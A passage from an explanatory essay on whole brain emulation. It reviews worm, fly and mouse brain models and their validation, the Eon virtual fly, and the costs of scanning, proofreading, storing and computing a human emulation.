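The last step is to check the result, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that the field has no standard tests for this. If a simulation disagrees with a recording, the fault may lie in the software, the scan, the recording or some mechanism that nobody has thought of. Sandberg, who took part in the LessWrong discussion, expected AI assistants to speed up the search for the first three kinds of fault, but thought unknown mechanisms would remain difficult to find. He worried that researchers might keep adjusting a bad model until it fitted. As a safeguard, he suggested disguising an artificial network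 whose function is known as brain tissue, producing a fake scan of it and seeing whether the team can recover the original. This test would catch many errors, but it could not reveal unknown mechanisms, because its designers could include only those they knew about.

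## What the worm, fly and mouse models have shown

Researchers can model an animal's brain and study where the model and the animal differ, to look for mechanisms that nobody has thought of. They have worked mostly on a worm, the fruit fly and the mouse.

### A worm with 302 neurons

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and lives for about two weeks. It crawls towards food, backs away from harm and can learn to associate a smell with either. The 1986 map of its neural connections, or connectome, lists about 5,000 synapses between neurons, 2,000 contacts with muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Biologists pieced it together from five animals. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, as many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ from one worm to the next.

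An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes more than 25 years of attempts to simulate the worm. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University released a virtual worm that reacted to a poke on the head. The group knew how the cells were wired but not their electrical properties, so it used machine learning to find values that produced the right reaction. OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in 2011, stalled for lack of data. Also in 2011, David Dalrymple (the davidad of the later uploading plan) was preparing to switch worm neurons on and off with light thousands of times and record the effects. He wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still unsolved in 2020, but he abandoned the project in 2012.

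The problem was still open at the end of 2025. *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), the newsletter of the Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes emulation, acknowledges that nobody has a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons. Dalrymple's forecast failed although he had a connectome and needed little computing, which supports the suspicion that building the functional model is the least predictable step.

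One of the worm's smell neurons releases a chemical that excites one target and quietens another because the two have different receptors. The wiring map doesn't record these receptors. Most of the worm's neurons also seem to signal with a smoothly varying voltage rather than pulses, so a modeller has to know how each cell responds at every voltage. Researchers can measure these responses with electrodes, but in only about three neurons at a time.

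Some signals between the worm's neurons don't follow the wiring map. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Randi's team used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and filmed how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often flowed differently from what the wiring suggested, because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch. Neuropeptides are one class of these chemicals, and biologists have identified 461 pairs of a neuropeptide and its receptor. As of 2025, no simulation of the worm included them.

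BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is one of the most complete worm models so far. It has 136 neurons, each divided into tiny compartments, and 14 types of ion channel, the pores that carry electric current through a cell's membrane. The team checked its cell models against electrode recordings from five neurons and chose parameters for the others by grouping them by function. An algorithm then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The network drives 96 muscles in a simulated body and receives signals from the body's surroundings. The virtual worm zigzags towards the source of a chemical, much as a real one does.

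To judge the fit, the team looked at how closely the activity of each pair of neurons rose and fell together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average squared difference between model and recordings was 0.076, so a typical error was

√0.076 ≈ 0.28

That is a moderate error on such a scale. The team had tuned the synapses to reproduce recorded activity, so the error mainly measures how well the model can fit data. Predicting new data would be a harder test.

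BAAIWorm leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons and reproduces one behaviour. The essay in Asterisk sets a stricter standard, under which a simulated worm should respond to a poke or a flash of light as a real one would, and keep behaving like a worm without its errors growing. Even if researchers had such a model, they could not fully check its neural activity against a real worm's, because nobody has recorded 90 per cent of a worm's neurons at once. One of the larger sets of recordings covers about 150 neurons in the head, for 16 minutes per animal and at fewer than two images a second.

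### A fly's wiring and one adjustable number

Philip Shiu and colleagues fitted far less than this in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, which they published in *Nature* in 2024. They started from the connectome of a female fruit fly's brain, with more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They treated every neuron as a leaky store of charge with the same constants. When neuron j fires, it changes the input to neuron i in proportion to

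W · sⱼ · Aᵢⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from j to i, sⱼ is +1 if j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them, and W is one number for the whole brain. The connectome supplies A. Software supplied s by guessing from electron microscope pictures which chemical each neuron releases. That left only W to fit. Shiu's team set it so that when the neurons that taste sugar fire 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart reaches about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

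They then tested the model on feeding and antenna cleaning. They activated taste or touch neurons in the model, noted which others responded, and compared the results with images of neural activity in live flies. To find which neurons feeding depended on, they switched off neurons in the model, then checked the results against flies with the same neurons switched off. They also used the model to find neurons that could trigger mouthpart movement on their own, then used light to activate those neurons in live flies.

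Zanichelli and four colleagues, including Shiu, report that the model was right in 91 per cent of 164 predictions, or about 149. These predictions concern particular neurons in circuits that biologists had already studied closely, so the figure doesn't measure what share of the brain's neurons the model gets right or how much of a fly's behaviour it reproduces. The figure is also less impressive if many of the experiments found no effect. If 120 of the 164 found none, for instance, a model that always predicted no effect would score 73 per cent.

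The figure of 95 per cent in press reports comes from Alex Wissner-Gross, a cofounder of Eon Systems, who announced the company's virtual fly in March 2026. He wrote in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* that Shiu's model had predicted motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy. Futurism then presented the number as a result of the *Nature* study. The study's abstract gives no percentage, and the model had no body, so the closest it came to motor behaviour was the firing of motor neurons. The 91 per cent figure has better support, because its source gives the number of predictions and was co-written by someone who built the model.

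Shiu's model leaves out a great deal. Its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, while many real ones are active all the time. Inhibition therefore does nothing in the model unless something else is exciting the same neuron. The model has no gap junctions, and it treats dopamine and serotonin as purely excitatory, although in a real brain they often change how neurons respond to other signals. It did remarkably well despite these omissions. Another team later used it to identify circuits that make a walking fly stop, so it also works beyond the circuit used to set W. In a fly, synapse counts seem to reveal much about which neurons drive which, at least along short paths from the senses to the muscles.

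Also in 2024, Lappalainen and colleagues combined wiring data with more parameter fitting. They modelled 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system, repeated across the field of view to make about 45,000 neurons. The connectome determined which cells were connected and by how many synapses. The team set each cell type's electrical properties, and the strength of a synapse between each pair of types, by training the network to detect movement in film clips. They used no recordings from neurons in training, but the model's cells still developed responses that biologists had measured in flies, such as a preference for movement in one direction.

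This depended heavily on the right wiring and synapse signs, which is good evidence that the connectome was contributing. But the modeller must also know what a circuit does in order to choose a task to train it on. Nobody could specify the task for most of a human brain, which is the kind of missing knowledge Byrnes warned about.

### A brain model in a virtual body

Eon Systems connected both of these fly models to a simulated body. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the corresponding sensory neurons in Shiu's model. The program computes the brain's response, reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain, and converts it into instructions such as "turn" or "walk faster". The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, which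 changes what the fly senses.

The body is NeuroMechFly, a published model with 87 joints. It came with controllers that its makers had trained to imitate walking flies, which Eon modified slightly. The brain model influenced when the simulated fly walked, turned, cleaned itself and ate, but the controllers determined how its legs moved. A real fly's nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord, does much of that work. Eon compares its approach to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine.

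Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affected the body. They used only a handful of these neurons, such as two types for steering and one for forward speed, while a fly has over a thousand neurons that carry signals down from the brain. The visual model was also running, but it hardly affected what the fly did, so Eon calls its contribution somewhat "decorative". In the brain model, neurons that detect an approaching object activate escape neurons, but the body had no escape behaviour.

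The virtual fly can't learn, because the model has no rules for updating its connections. Eon says hormones and internal states such as hunger are also largely missing. A real fly responds less to sugar after eating, but the virtual fly would respond the same way to every drop.

Wissner-Gross nevertheless called it "a copy of a biological brain". Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded with a preprint two weeks after Eon's announcement. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* describes how her team attached a simulation of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body. Signals from the body went to the worm's neurons, and an artificial network learned by trial and error to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements that made the body walk like a fly.

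Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus, a neuroscience centre in Virginia, told The Transmitter that any random network might produce a walking fly if connected to the body in this way. Eon had not published enough detail to tell whether its model was more accurate than a random one. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, largely agreed. He said it was fair to say the fly was not a full copy, and preferred to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Turaga's group had already made a virtual fly that walks and flies under the control of a trained network, without a connectome, as Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* explains.

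A lifelike walk is therefore no evidence that the brain model is right. Brunton's experiment does less to undermine Eon's claims about when the fly acts. Virtual dust activates touch neurons on the antennae, and the signal reaches the grooming neurons through Shiu's wiring, without a trained network in between. However, Shiu's team had already found this path before the model had a body. Eon connected the brain and body in a closed loop, but added little new evidence about the brain. Benjamin Cowley, a researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, suggested testing, as a control, whether a randomly connected brain can produce the same behaviours.

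### The male fly and the video games

In September 2026 a team led by Janelia, with Google and other partners, published the male fly connectome in *Cell*. It has about 166,700 neurons of 11,691 types and roughly 125 million connections, and it includes the nerve cord that Eon's fly lacked. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that one group of biologists used it to trace the paths from taste receptors on the fly's legs, wings and mouthparts into the brain, and on to circuits for swallowing and walking. One of them called the resulting diagram a tool for generating hypotheses, since it shows which neurons an experimenter might try next.

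Programmers found other uses within days. Alex Wormuth, a software engineer, connected the map to the 1993 video game *Doom*. According to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026), his program converts each frame into signals for 3,335 visual neurons that detect contrasts in light and 811 that receive colour, then translates the network's activity into turning, advancing and shooting. When the player's character takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine cells to discourage whatever the fly was doing. After thousands of rounds, the character still could not survive. Wormuth says in Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026) that the fly has killed an enemy, but he doubts it has learned that it needs to. Stimulating dopamine cells cannot teach a model anything unless the model also has rules for how dopamine changes synapses.

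In another demonstration, the network controlled Mario, who repeatedly ran into a wall. Someone else got a fly to park a car after hundreds of failures. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, saw such projects as confirming that the map is useful in practice, because they turn arbitrary sensory signals into decisions.

The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, was more sceptical. He looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most do not run all the way from sensation to movement. For example, one fly plays *Beat Saber*, a game of slicing blocks to music, but its programmer said it had trained too much on a single track and couldn't play others, so it makes little use of what it sees. Other programmers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, which could produce most of the behaviour by itself, and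 some adjusted the connections inside the connectome with the same kind of algorithm that trains AI. Mineault writes that in these cases "the connectome is beside the point".

He thinks a full loop through an unaltered connectome is still a research problem, though the nerve cord should make it easier because modellers can now follow commands from the brain towards the muscles. Jin, Zhu and colleagues had used a whole fly brain's wiring to control a virtual body several months earlier, in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026). Their fly moves stably in a range of tasks, but it too learned to do so by trial and error.

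Mineault also argues that flies may be an unusually easy case because their brains are wired much alike from fly to fly, and the wiring itself performs many of the functions. For instance, a ring of neurons works as a compass, with activity moving around the ring as the fly turns. In the mammalian cortex, learning determines much more of what a circuit does. So even complete success with flies would leave doubt about whether the same approach would work in people.

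### Models of the mouse cortex

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and researchers have mapped the connections in only a small part of it. The largest densely reconstructed piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons. Anyone who models a larger piece has to estimate the wiring.

In November 2025 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, developed with Japanese partners. It has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions, and runs on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The model divides each neuron into many compartments and tracks the voltage in each. The team built it from the institute's databases of cell types and of connections between regions. The announcement shows the cortex at rest and includes no comparison with recordings from a mouse. Anton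 Arkhipov, who worked on the project, called it "a technical milestone". The simulation is good evidence that computers can handle a cortex of this size in detail, but not that the model behaves like a real mouse cortex.

Researchers at the same institute had tested a smaller model more thoroughly. In 2020 Billeh and colleagues modelled a column of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. They adjusted the connection strengths layer by layer until the firing resembled recordings from mice. To check the model, they showed it moving stripes and compared each neuron class's firing rate and preferred orientation and direction with those of real neurons. They also altered the model's circuits to predict how the real cortex is wired, and independent experiments confirmed some of these predictions.

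But in 2023 Rimehaug and colleagues found that the model did not reproduce another kind of measurement, the pattern of electric currents at different depths in the cortex. They improved the match by changing the connection strengths and adding feedback from other brain areas. So a model can reproduce how often neurons fire but get the currents behind the firing wrong, much as a model of a lobster's neurons can match the recorded firing rate with the wrong settings.

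Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial neural network without using any wiring data. They used 900 minutes of recordings from 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching films, along with each mouse's running speed and pupil position. The network's central part is common to eight mice, and for a new mouse the team retrains only the parts that handle input and output. They tested how well the network predicted neurons' responses to films it had not been trained on, and checked that the simulated neurons preferred the same orientations and positions as the real ones. It is among the best current models of mouse vision, but it is not an emulation because its internal units do not correspond to cells or synapses.

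### How far the wiring goes

| Model | Source of the wiring | What the team fitted or chose | What they checked it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm, 2024 | Worm connectome | Synapse properties | Five cells, correlations between neurons, one behaviour |
| Shiu and colleagues, 2024 | Fly connectome | One number for the whole brain | 164 predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming |
| Lappalainen and colleagues, 2024 | Partial fly connectomes | Properties of cell types and their connections | Known responses of visual neurons |
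| Eon Systems, 2026 | Fly connectome | Links between brain and body | Recognisable behaviour, with no published measurements |
| Billeh and colleagues, 2020 | Estimates for mouse cortex | Connection strengths | Responses to moving stripes |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | None | The whole network | Responses to new films |
| Allen Institute, 2025 | Estimates for mouse cortex | Cell models from its databases | No comparison in the announcement |

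Models built from wiring data with almost no fitting have worked best for predicting which neurons respond soon after a stimulus. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a similar success in a young zebrafish, in which Vishwanathan's team reconstructed about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in the part of the brainstem that holds the eyes steady. The team used synapse counts as connection strengths in a very simple model. Although the wiring came from one fish, the model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons in 20 other fish respond to eye position.

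When modellers wanted realistic movement or detailed activity, they had to fit more of the model to data. A flexible enough fit can succeed even with the wrong brain, as Brunton's did. Teams can guard against this by scrambling the wiring and checking that the model gets worse. They can also test the model on a kind of measurement they didn't use for fitting, as Rimehaug's team did.

Researchers have not run some of the most important tests. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that nobody has simulated a whole fly brain with every neuron active at its normal resting level. Without this background activity, modellers can't study how a stimulus changes what the brain was already doing. Researchers also rarely have both the wiring and the recorded activity of the same animal, so they usually compare one animal's wiring map with another's behaviour.

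This makes it hard to test whether a model reproduces the behavior of a particular animal. Flies would suit such a test because even genetically identical flies have individual habits that last for days, such as a tendency to turn left. A team could scan a fly that prefers left turns and check whether its model also turns left more often, but nobody has reported doing this.

Nobody has shown that a scan preserves what an animal has learned, either. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed testing this by training an insect before scanning it, but nobody has tried it yet. The Carboncopies Foundation and a partner organisation offer a $100,000 prize to the first team that reads a non-trivial memory or other learned function from a static map of synapses. At their meeting in November 2025, they gave four papers smaller awards for progress, but nobody had won the main prize.

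## What it would take to scan and run a human brain

Nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse brain, let alone a human one, so estimates for a human scan start from much smaller pieces of tissue. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show synapses is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. The computing power needed to run an emulation is easier to estimate, because researchers can count the operations in a set of equations, but the answer depends on how detailed those equations have to be.

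### Seeing a synapse

A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres wide, and the thinnest fibres that lead to one are about 50 nanometres across. Tracing these fibres requires images with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres on a side, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. An ordinary light microscope blurs together anything closer than about 250 nanometres sideways or 550 nanometres in depth.

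Electron microscopes avoid this limit because they use electrons instead of light. Technicians first stain the tissue with heavy metals, which make the cell membranes stand out. Some machines then send an electron beam through a slice 30 to 100 nanometres thick, while others image the surface of a block, shave off a thin layer and image the next surface. A human brain cut into slices 30 nanometres thick would cover 40,000 square metres, or between five and six football pitches.

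The fastest machines split the beam into 91 smaller ones, each scanning its own patch. They can record up to 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but operators have to change samples and repair faults, so the average over a year is only 100 to 200 million. Zanichelli and colleagues think automated sample handling and better beams could raise this tenfold or more.

Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead. Researchers soak the tissue in chemicals that form a gel, similar to the absorbent material in nappies, and treat the tissue so that it can stretch. When they add water, the gel swells evenly and carries the tissue's molecules with it. After sixteenfold expansion, two points that were 20 nanometres apart are 320 nanometres apart, and a light microscope can distinguish them. A whole human brain would swell to about five cubic metres, so a team would cut it into small blocks first.

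Researchers can also see some of the chemistry that electron microscopes don't show by adding fluorescent antibodies that stick to particular proteins in expanded tissue. In 2025 Tavakoli's team used a version of this method called LICONN on pieces of mouse brain. They resolved details about 20 nanometres across and 50 deep, traced neurons about as accurately as others had with electron microscopes, and marked proteins that distinguish excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones. The method was slow, taking 6.5 hours for a thousandth of a cubic millimetre.

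### From a mouse to a person

A microscope-year is the work of one microscope running day and night for a year. There are about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, so

microscope-years = voxels / (voxels per second × 3.16 × 10⁷)

A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres divides into 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels, each 10 nanometres wide. At 200 million voxels a second, one electron microscope would need 79 years to scan it, and twenty would need about four. A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres is 2,400 times larger and would take one microscope 190,000 years. Finishing in a decade would take 19,000 microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues quote an estimate of 30,000, which corresponds to an average speed of 127 million voxels a second over the decade, well within the range of present machines.

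These microscopes cost between $0.5 million and $10 million each, and about as much again to maintain for three to five years. If each one lasted five years, the human scan would use up 38,000 of them, at a total cost of $38 billion to $760 billion. Schons cites a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that put the cost of imaging a mouse brain at $200 million to $300 million. Multiplying that by 2,400 gives a second estimate for the human scan, $480 billion to $720 billion.

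Expansion microscopy would be even slower at the speed of Tavakoli's team, taking 370 microscope-years for a mouse brain and about 890,000 for a human brain. But the team used a standard laboratory microscope. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on LessWrong, considers a type that lights up a thin sheet of tissue at once and records voxels 56 times as fast. Scanning a human brain in a year would take about 16,000 of these microscopes, which would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion at $175,000 to $250,000 each. However, they do not yet resolve enough detail to trace every neuron, and nobody has combined them with Tavakoli's preparation at the required resolution.

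The memo's figures are rough. Its author worked with an AI model, which wrote most of the appendices, and some of the statements are wrong. The text describes twenty electron microscopes scanning a mouse brain in four years as something that has already happened, but this is a projection. One appendix gives 16 centimetres as the side of a one-millimetre block after sixteenfold expansion, but the correct figure is 1.6 centimetres. This error makes the volume of each block a thousand times too large, but it doesn't affect the figure of 16,000 microscope-years, which follows from the stated speeds.

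A scan could also take much longer if emulation depends on many proteins. Each round of imaging can show four to six, and Schons warns that modellers might need hundreds. At five per round, even 100 proteins would take 20 rounds, or 320,000 microscope-years if every round had to be equally sharp. Software may shorten the scan, since Tavakoli's team trained a network to predict the locations of certain synaptic proteins from the shape of the tissue alone.

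A mouse brain would be the obvious one to scan before a human brain. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health began a programme to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. The male fly map of September 2026 took about four years, according to The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*, and its makers plan to eventually use their methods on mice. A mouse brain has about 10,000 times the volume of a fly's.

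### Tracing and proofreading

A neuron's output fibre crosses 50,000 images for every millimetre of its length, if the images are 20 nanometres apart. Suppose the tracing software has a probability p of losing the fibre at each image. The chance that it follows the whole millimetre correctly is

(1 − p)^50,000

If the chance of a mistake at each step of tracing a nerve fibre is one in 100,000, and mistakes are independent, the chance of tracing it through 50,000 steps without a mistake is 61 per cent. If the chance of a mistake at each step is one in 10,000, this falls to less than 1 per cent. Some human fibres run for many centimetres, so even very rare mistakes leave most of the long ones broken or joined to the wrong cell.

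Damaged tissue makes this harder. For the male fly, Google's researchers used a generative model to fill the narrow gaps between neighbouring blocks, as Michał Januszewski of Google explains in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. The model fills each gap with a plausible guess, which helps the tracing software but adds no information about what was there.

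Schons says that correcting the software's mistakes by hand takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron but can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron with many branches. The Wellcome Trust expected proofreading a mouse brain to cost $7 billion to $21 billion, far more than imaging it. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron and had finished only 104 of about 16,000 cells when they released the data. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people.

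Proofreading is the cost that AI is reducing fastest. In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, a system that proposes ways to join fragments of neurons and rejects those that don't look like real cells. On high-quality images it sped up proofreading 84-fold. If the same gain applied to a whole mouse brain, the Wellcome Trust's estimate for proofreading would fall to $83–250 million, and the total, including imaging, would fall from $7.2–21.3 billion to $280–550 million. Imaging would then be more than half the cost, so better proofreading alone could not halve the total again.

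An 84-fold gain is not enough for a human brain. Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that rate, a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours and a human brain 18 billion hours. If people had to supervise throughout and earned $10 an hour, as outsourced proofreaders do, the human brain would cost about $180 billion. Mapping a human brain at a reasonable price therefore requires proofreading with almost no people.

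E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart by giving each one a random combination of marker proteins, which serves as a barcode. If each of 25 markers can be present or absent, about 34 million codes are possible. That is far fewer than the neurons in a human brain, but a shared code causes the most trouble when the two neurons are connected. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that about 10 million human neurons, or roughly one in 8,000, would share a code with a neuron they connect to. The markers are usually delivered by a virus and have to reach the neurons before the brain is preserved, so a person who wanted a barcoded scan would have to accept the infection while alive. One advanced virus reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of brain cells.

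The cost of fully mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to around $100 in recent zebrafish projects. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 by 2030. At that price, a mouse map would cost $70 million and a human one $86 billion. Schons estimates about $100 billion for the first human map by multiplying his mouse estimate by a thousand. His figure for the human map assumes nearly automatic proofreading but today's prices for microscopes and storage. Since he expects the entire first human emulation to cost only tens of billions, he must be counting on those prices to fall.

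He doubts that AI will speed up everything else as much as it has sped up proofreading. Fixing, staining and expanding tissue take as long as the chemistry requires, and an emulation project has dozens of steps that depend on earlier ones. If a team finds after scanning a brain that it failed to record an important protein, it may also have no tissue left to rescan.

### Storing the images

At two bytes per voxel, the images of a human brain would fill about 2.4 zettabytes. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website for a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), gives about half that, which corresponds to one byte per voxel. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, and one estimate put all the world's digital storage in 2025 at 16 zettabytes.

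Neither the storage nor the data rate is likely to stop the project. Researchers have already compressed such images 128-fold without harming the reconstruction. The same compression would reduce 2.4 zettabytes to about 19 exabytes (19 million terabytes), which large technology companies can store. A scan that took a year would produce about 600 trillion bits a second before compression and 5 trillion afterwards. Particle detectors at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, generate around 8,000 trillion bits a second before filtering.

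If each of 170 trillion synapses takes 100 bits to describe, as the LessWrong memo assumes, the finished map would fit in about two petabytes, a millionth of the size of the uncompressed images. But early teams would have to keep far more data than that, since they wouldn't yet know which details an emulation needs.

| Quantity | Mouse brain | Human brain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope-years | 80 | 190,000 | Extrapolated from the average speed of present machines |
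| Expansion microscope-years, standard microscope | 370 | 890,000 | Extrapolated from 0.001 cubic millimetres |
| Expansion microscope-years, faster microscope | 7 | 16,000 | Guess that two separate methods will work together |
| Uncompressed images | 1 exabyte | 2.4 zettabytes | Calculated from volume and resolution |
| Proofreading at PATHFINDER's speed | 7.4 million hours | 18 billion hours | Extrapolated from a test on small samples |
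| First wiring map | $100 million to a few hundred million | About $100 billion | Schons's estimate |

### Counting the operations

Zanichelli and colleagues calculate the computing power needed for frozen emulations at two levels of detail. The simpler model treats each neuron as a leaky store of charge, which takes 4 to 40 operations per neuron per millisecond, and gives each synapse a fixed strength. The more detailed model divides each neuron into five compartments and tracks the flow of charged atoms through each compartment's membrane. Its synapses weaken or strengthen for up to a few seconds after use.

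The LessWrong memo takes the cost of each part of the detailed model from the data published with the report. A neuron needs 3.45 million operations a second. A synapse needs 80,000, or eight operations at each of 10,000 steps a second. For the whole brain,

neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 3.45 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷

synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 10⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹

Simulating the synapses accounts for 98 per cent of the computation. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, does about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second of the kind required, so the model would need about 209,000 H100s to run as fast as a living brain.

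AI data centres can be much slower at simulating a brain than their peak speeds suggest. Zanichelli and colleagues mention xAI's Colossus cluster, whose first 100,000 H100 chips could in theory do over 10²⁰ operations a second. The chips reach that speed only when they multiply large blocks of numbers, as they do when running AI models. A brain's connections are too sparse and irregular to be simulated efficiently this way. On ordinary arithmetic, the same cluster would do about 6.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly half of what the detailed model needs.

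The detailed model is still simple compared with a real neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom's electrical model, which has ten thousand compartments per neuron, needs about 700 times as much computing. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful emulation might need hundreds of compartments per neuron, or something more complex. They also don't estimate the computing needed to fit the model to data before running it, because that depends too much on the model and the data.

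### Why memory may matter more

Memory bandwidth would run short before arithmetic. If each synapse takes 16 bytes of memory and the program reads all 170 trillion of them at each of the 10,000 steps per second, it would have to move 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes a second. An H100 can read about 3 × 10¹² bytes a second from its memory, so the simulation would need nine million chips, and most of them would be waiting for data.

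Programmers can avoid most of this by updating a synapse only when a signal arrives. If neurons fire about once a second on average, the program can skip all but one in 10,000 synapse updates and calculate what happened in between from a formula. It must still update the neurons at every step. On these figures, the total falls by a factor of about 44, to about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which 4,800 chips could do. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a larger saving of several orders of magnitude, even with detailed neurons.

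The chips must still hold every synapse, active or not. At 16 bytes each, the synapses take up 2.7 petabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs 34,000 chips just to store them. Including rules for lasting changes in synapses could double the memory each one needs. Storing less precise numbers would reduce the total. So would leaving out the weakest synapses, though nobody has shown that a brain model still works without them. The memo's author estimates 20,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to 40,000. Schons also estimates about 20,000, but the agreement is weak evidence because both estimates rely on the same report. The Allen Institute, where one of the report's authors works, says the model would need something like an entire data centre.

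Newer chips have more memory, and about 9,400 chips with 288 gigabytes each would hold 2.7 petabytes. But over the past two decades or so, chips' peak arithmetic speed has grown 3-fold every two years, the speed of reading memory only 1.6-fold, and the speed of links between chips only 1.4-fold. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows about 240-fold in ten years, memory speed about 10-fold and link speed about 5-fold.

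### How fast it could run

The largest attempt so far shows how much the links between chips matter. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion very simple neurons on 14,012 chips, and the simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a living brain. It had 47.8 trillion synapses, little more than a quarter of the number assumed above. The team estimated the wiring from brain scans about a million times too coarse to show a cell. The simulation therefore measures what computers could do in 2023, but gives little evidence about whether a model of that size would think.

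Better hardware should bring an emulation up to the speed of a living brain, but going much faster is harder. At that speed, the chips have 100 microseconds to complete each step and exchange signals. With 20,000 chips, each would handle 4.3 million neurons, which would take about 11 microseconds per step with less precise numbers and 22 with standard ones. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* concludes that such an emulation could run up to five times as fast as a person.

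This seems too optimistic, given the memo's own figures for memory. The program moves about 64 bytes each time a signal reaches a synapse. With one signal per synapse per second, that comes to 1.1 × 10¹⁶ bytes a second at normal speed and 5.4 × 10¹⁶ at five times normal speed. In principle, 20,000 chips can read 6 × 10¹⁶ bytes a second. But the program would be fetching small pieces of data from scattered places, and the memo assumes the chips can do this at only 10 to 30 per cent of that speed, or at most 1.8 × 10¹⁶ bytes a second. The chips could therefore run one emulation at about normal speed, but not at five times that.

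A richer owner could run the brain faster by adding chips, since each chip would then have fewer synapses to simulate. This stops working when messages between chips take too long. At a hundred times normal speed, a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a signal takes to travel from one chip to another and back.

### The price of an hour

At $2 an hour for each H100, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, and the memo's full range is $20,000 to $80,000. Running one emulation continuously for a year would cost about $350 million. A senior professional costs roughly $200 an hour, so an emulation working at normal speed would cost 200 times as much. If the price fell threefold every two years, the rate at which chips' arithmetic has improved, the emulation would cost the same as the professional in about ten years. If it fell only 1.6-fold every two years, the rate at which memory speed has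 improved, that would take about 23 years.

All of this depends on five compartments per neuron being enough. With 500, the neurons alone would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and updating synapses less often would not reduce that number. The emulation would then need more than 440,000 chips and cost nearly $900,000 an hour.

Present AI is far cheaper than either. A text of 2,000 words is about 3,000 tokens, which costs 3 to 9 cents at the memo's prices of $10 to $30 per million tokens. An emulated writer who spent three hours on it would cost $120,000, more than a million times as much. This comparison overstates the gap, because many models generate a lot of intermediate reasoning before they answer. But even with a hundred times as many tokens, the AI's text would cost $3 to $9. The memo also estimates that the emulation's 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading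 AI model at once.

Much of this difference comes from copying the brain's mechanisms instead of only matching its abilities. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts on how much computing power would be enough to perform the brain's tasks by any method. His central estimate was about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which 15 H100s could do for $30 an hour. He assumed a suitable program and did not claim that anyone knew how to write one.

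## Brain simulation and weather forecasting compared step by step

Weather was Lee's main example of a natural system that people can simulate only roughly. Meteorologists have simulated it on computers since 1950 and regularly check the results against the actual weather, so their record shows how well an approximate simulation can work.

### How forecasters make a forecast

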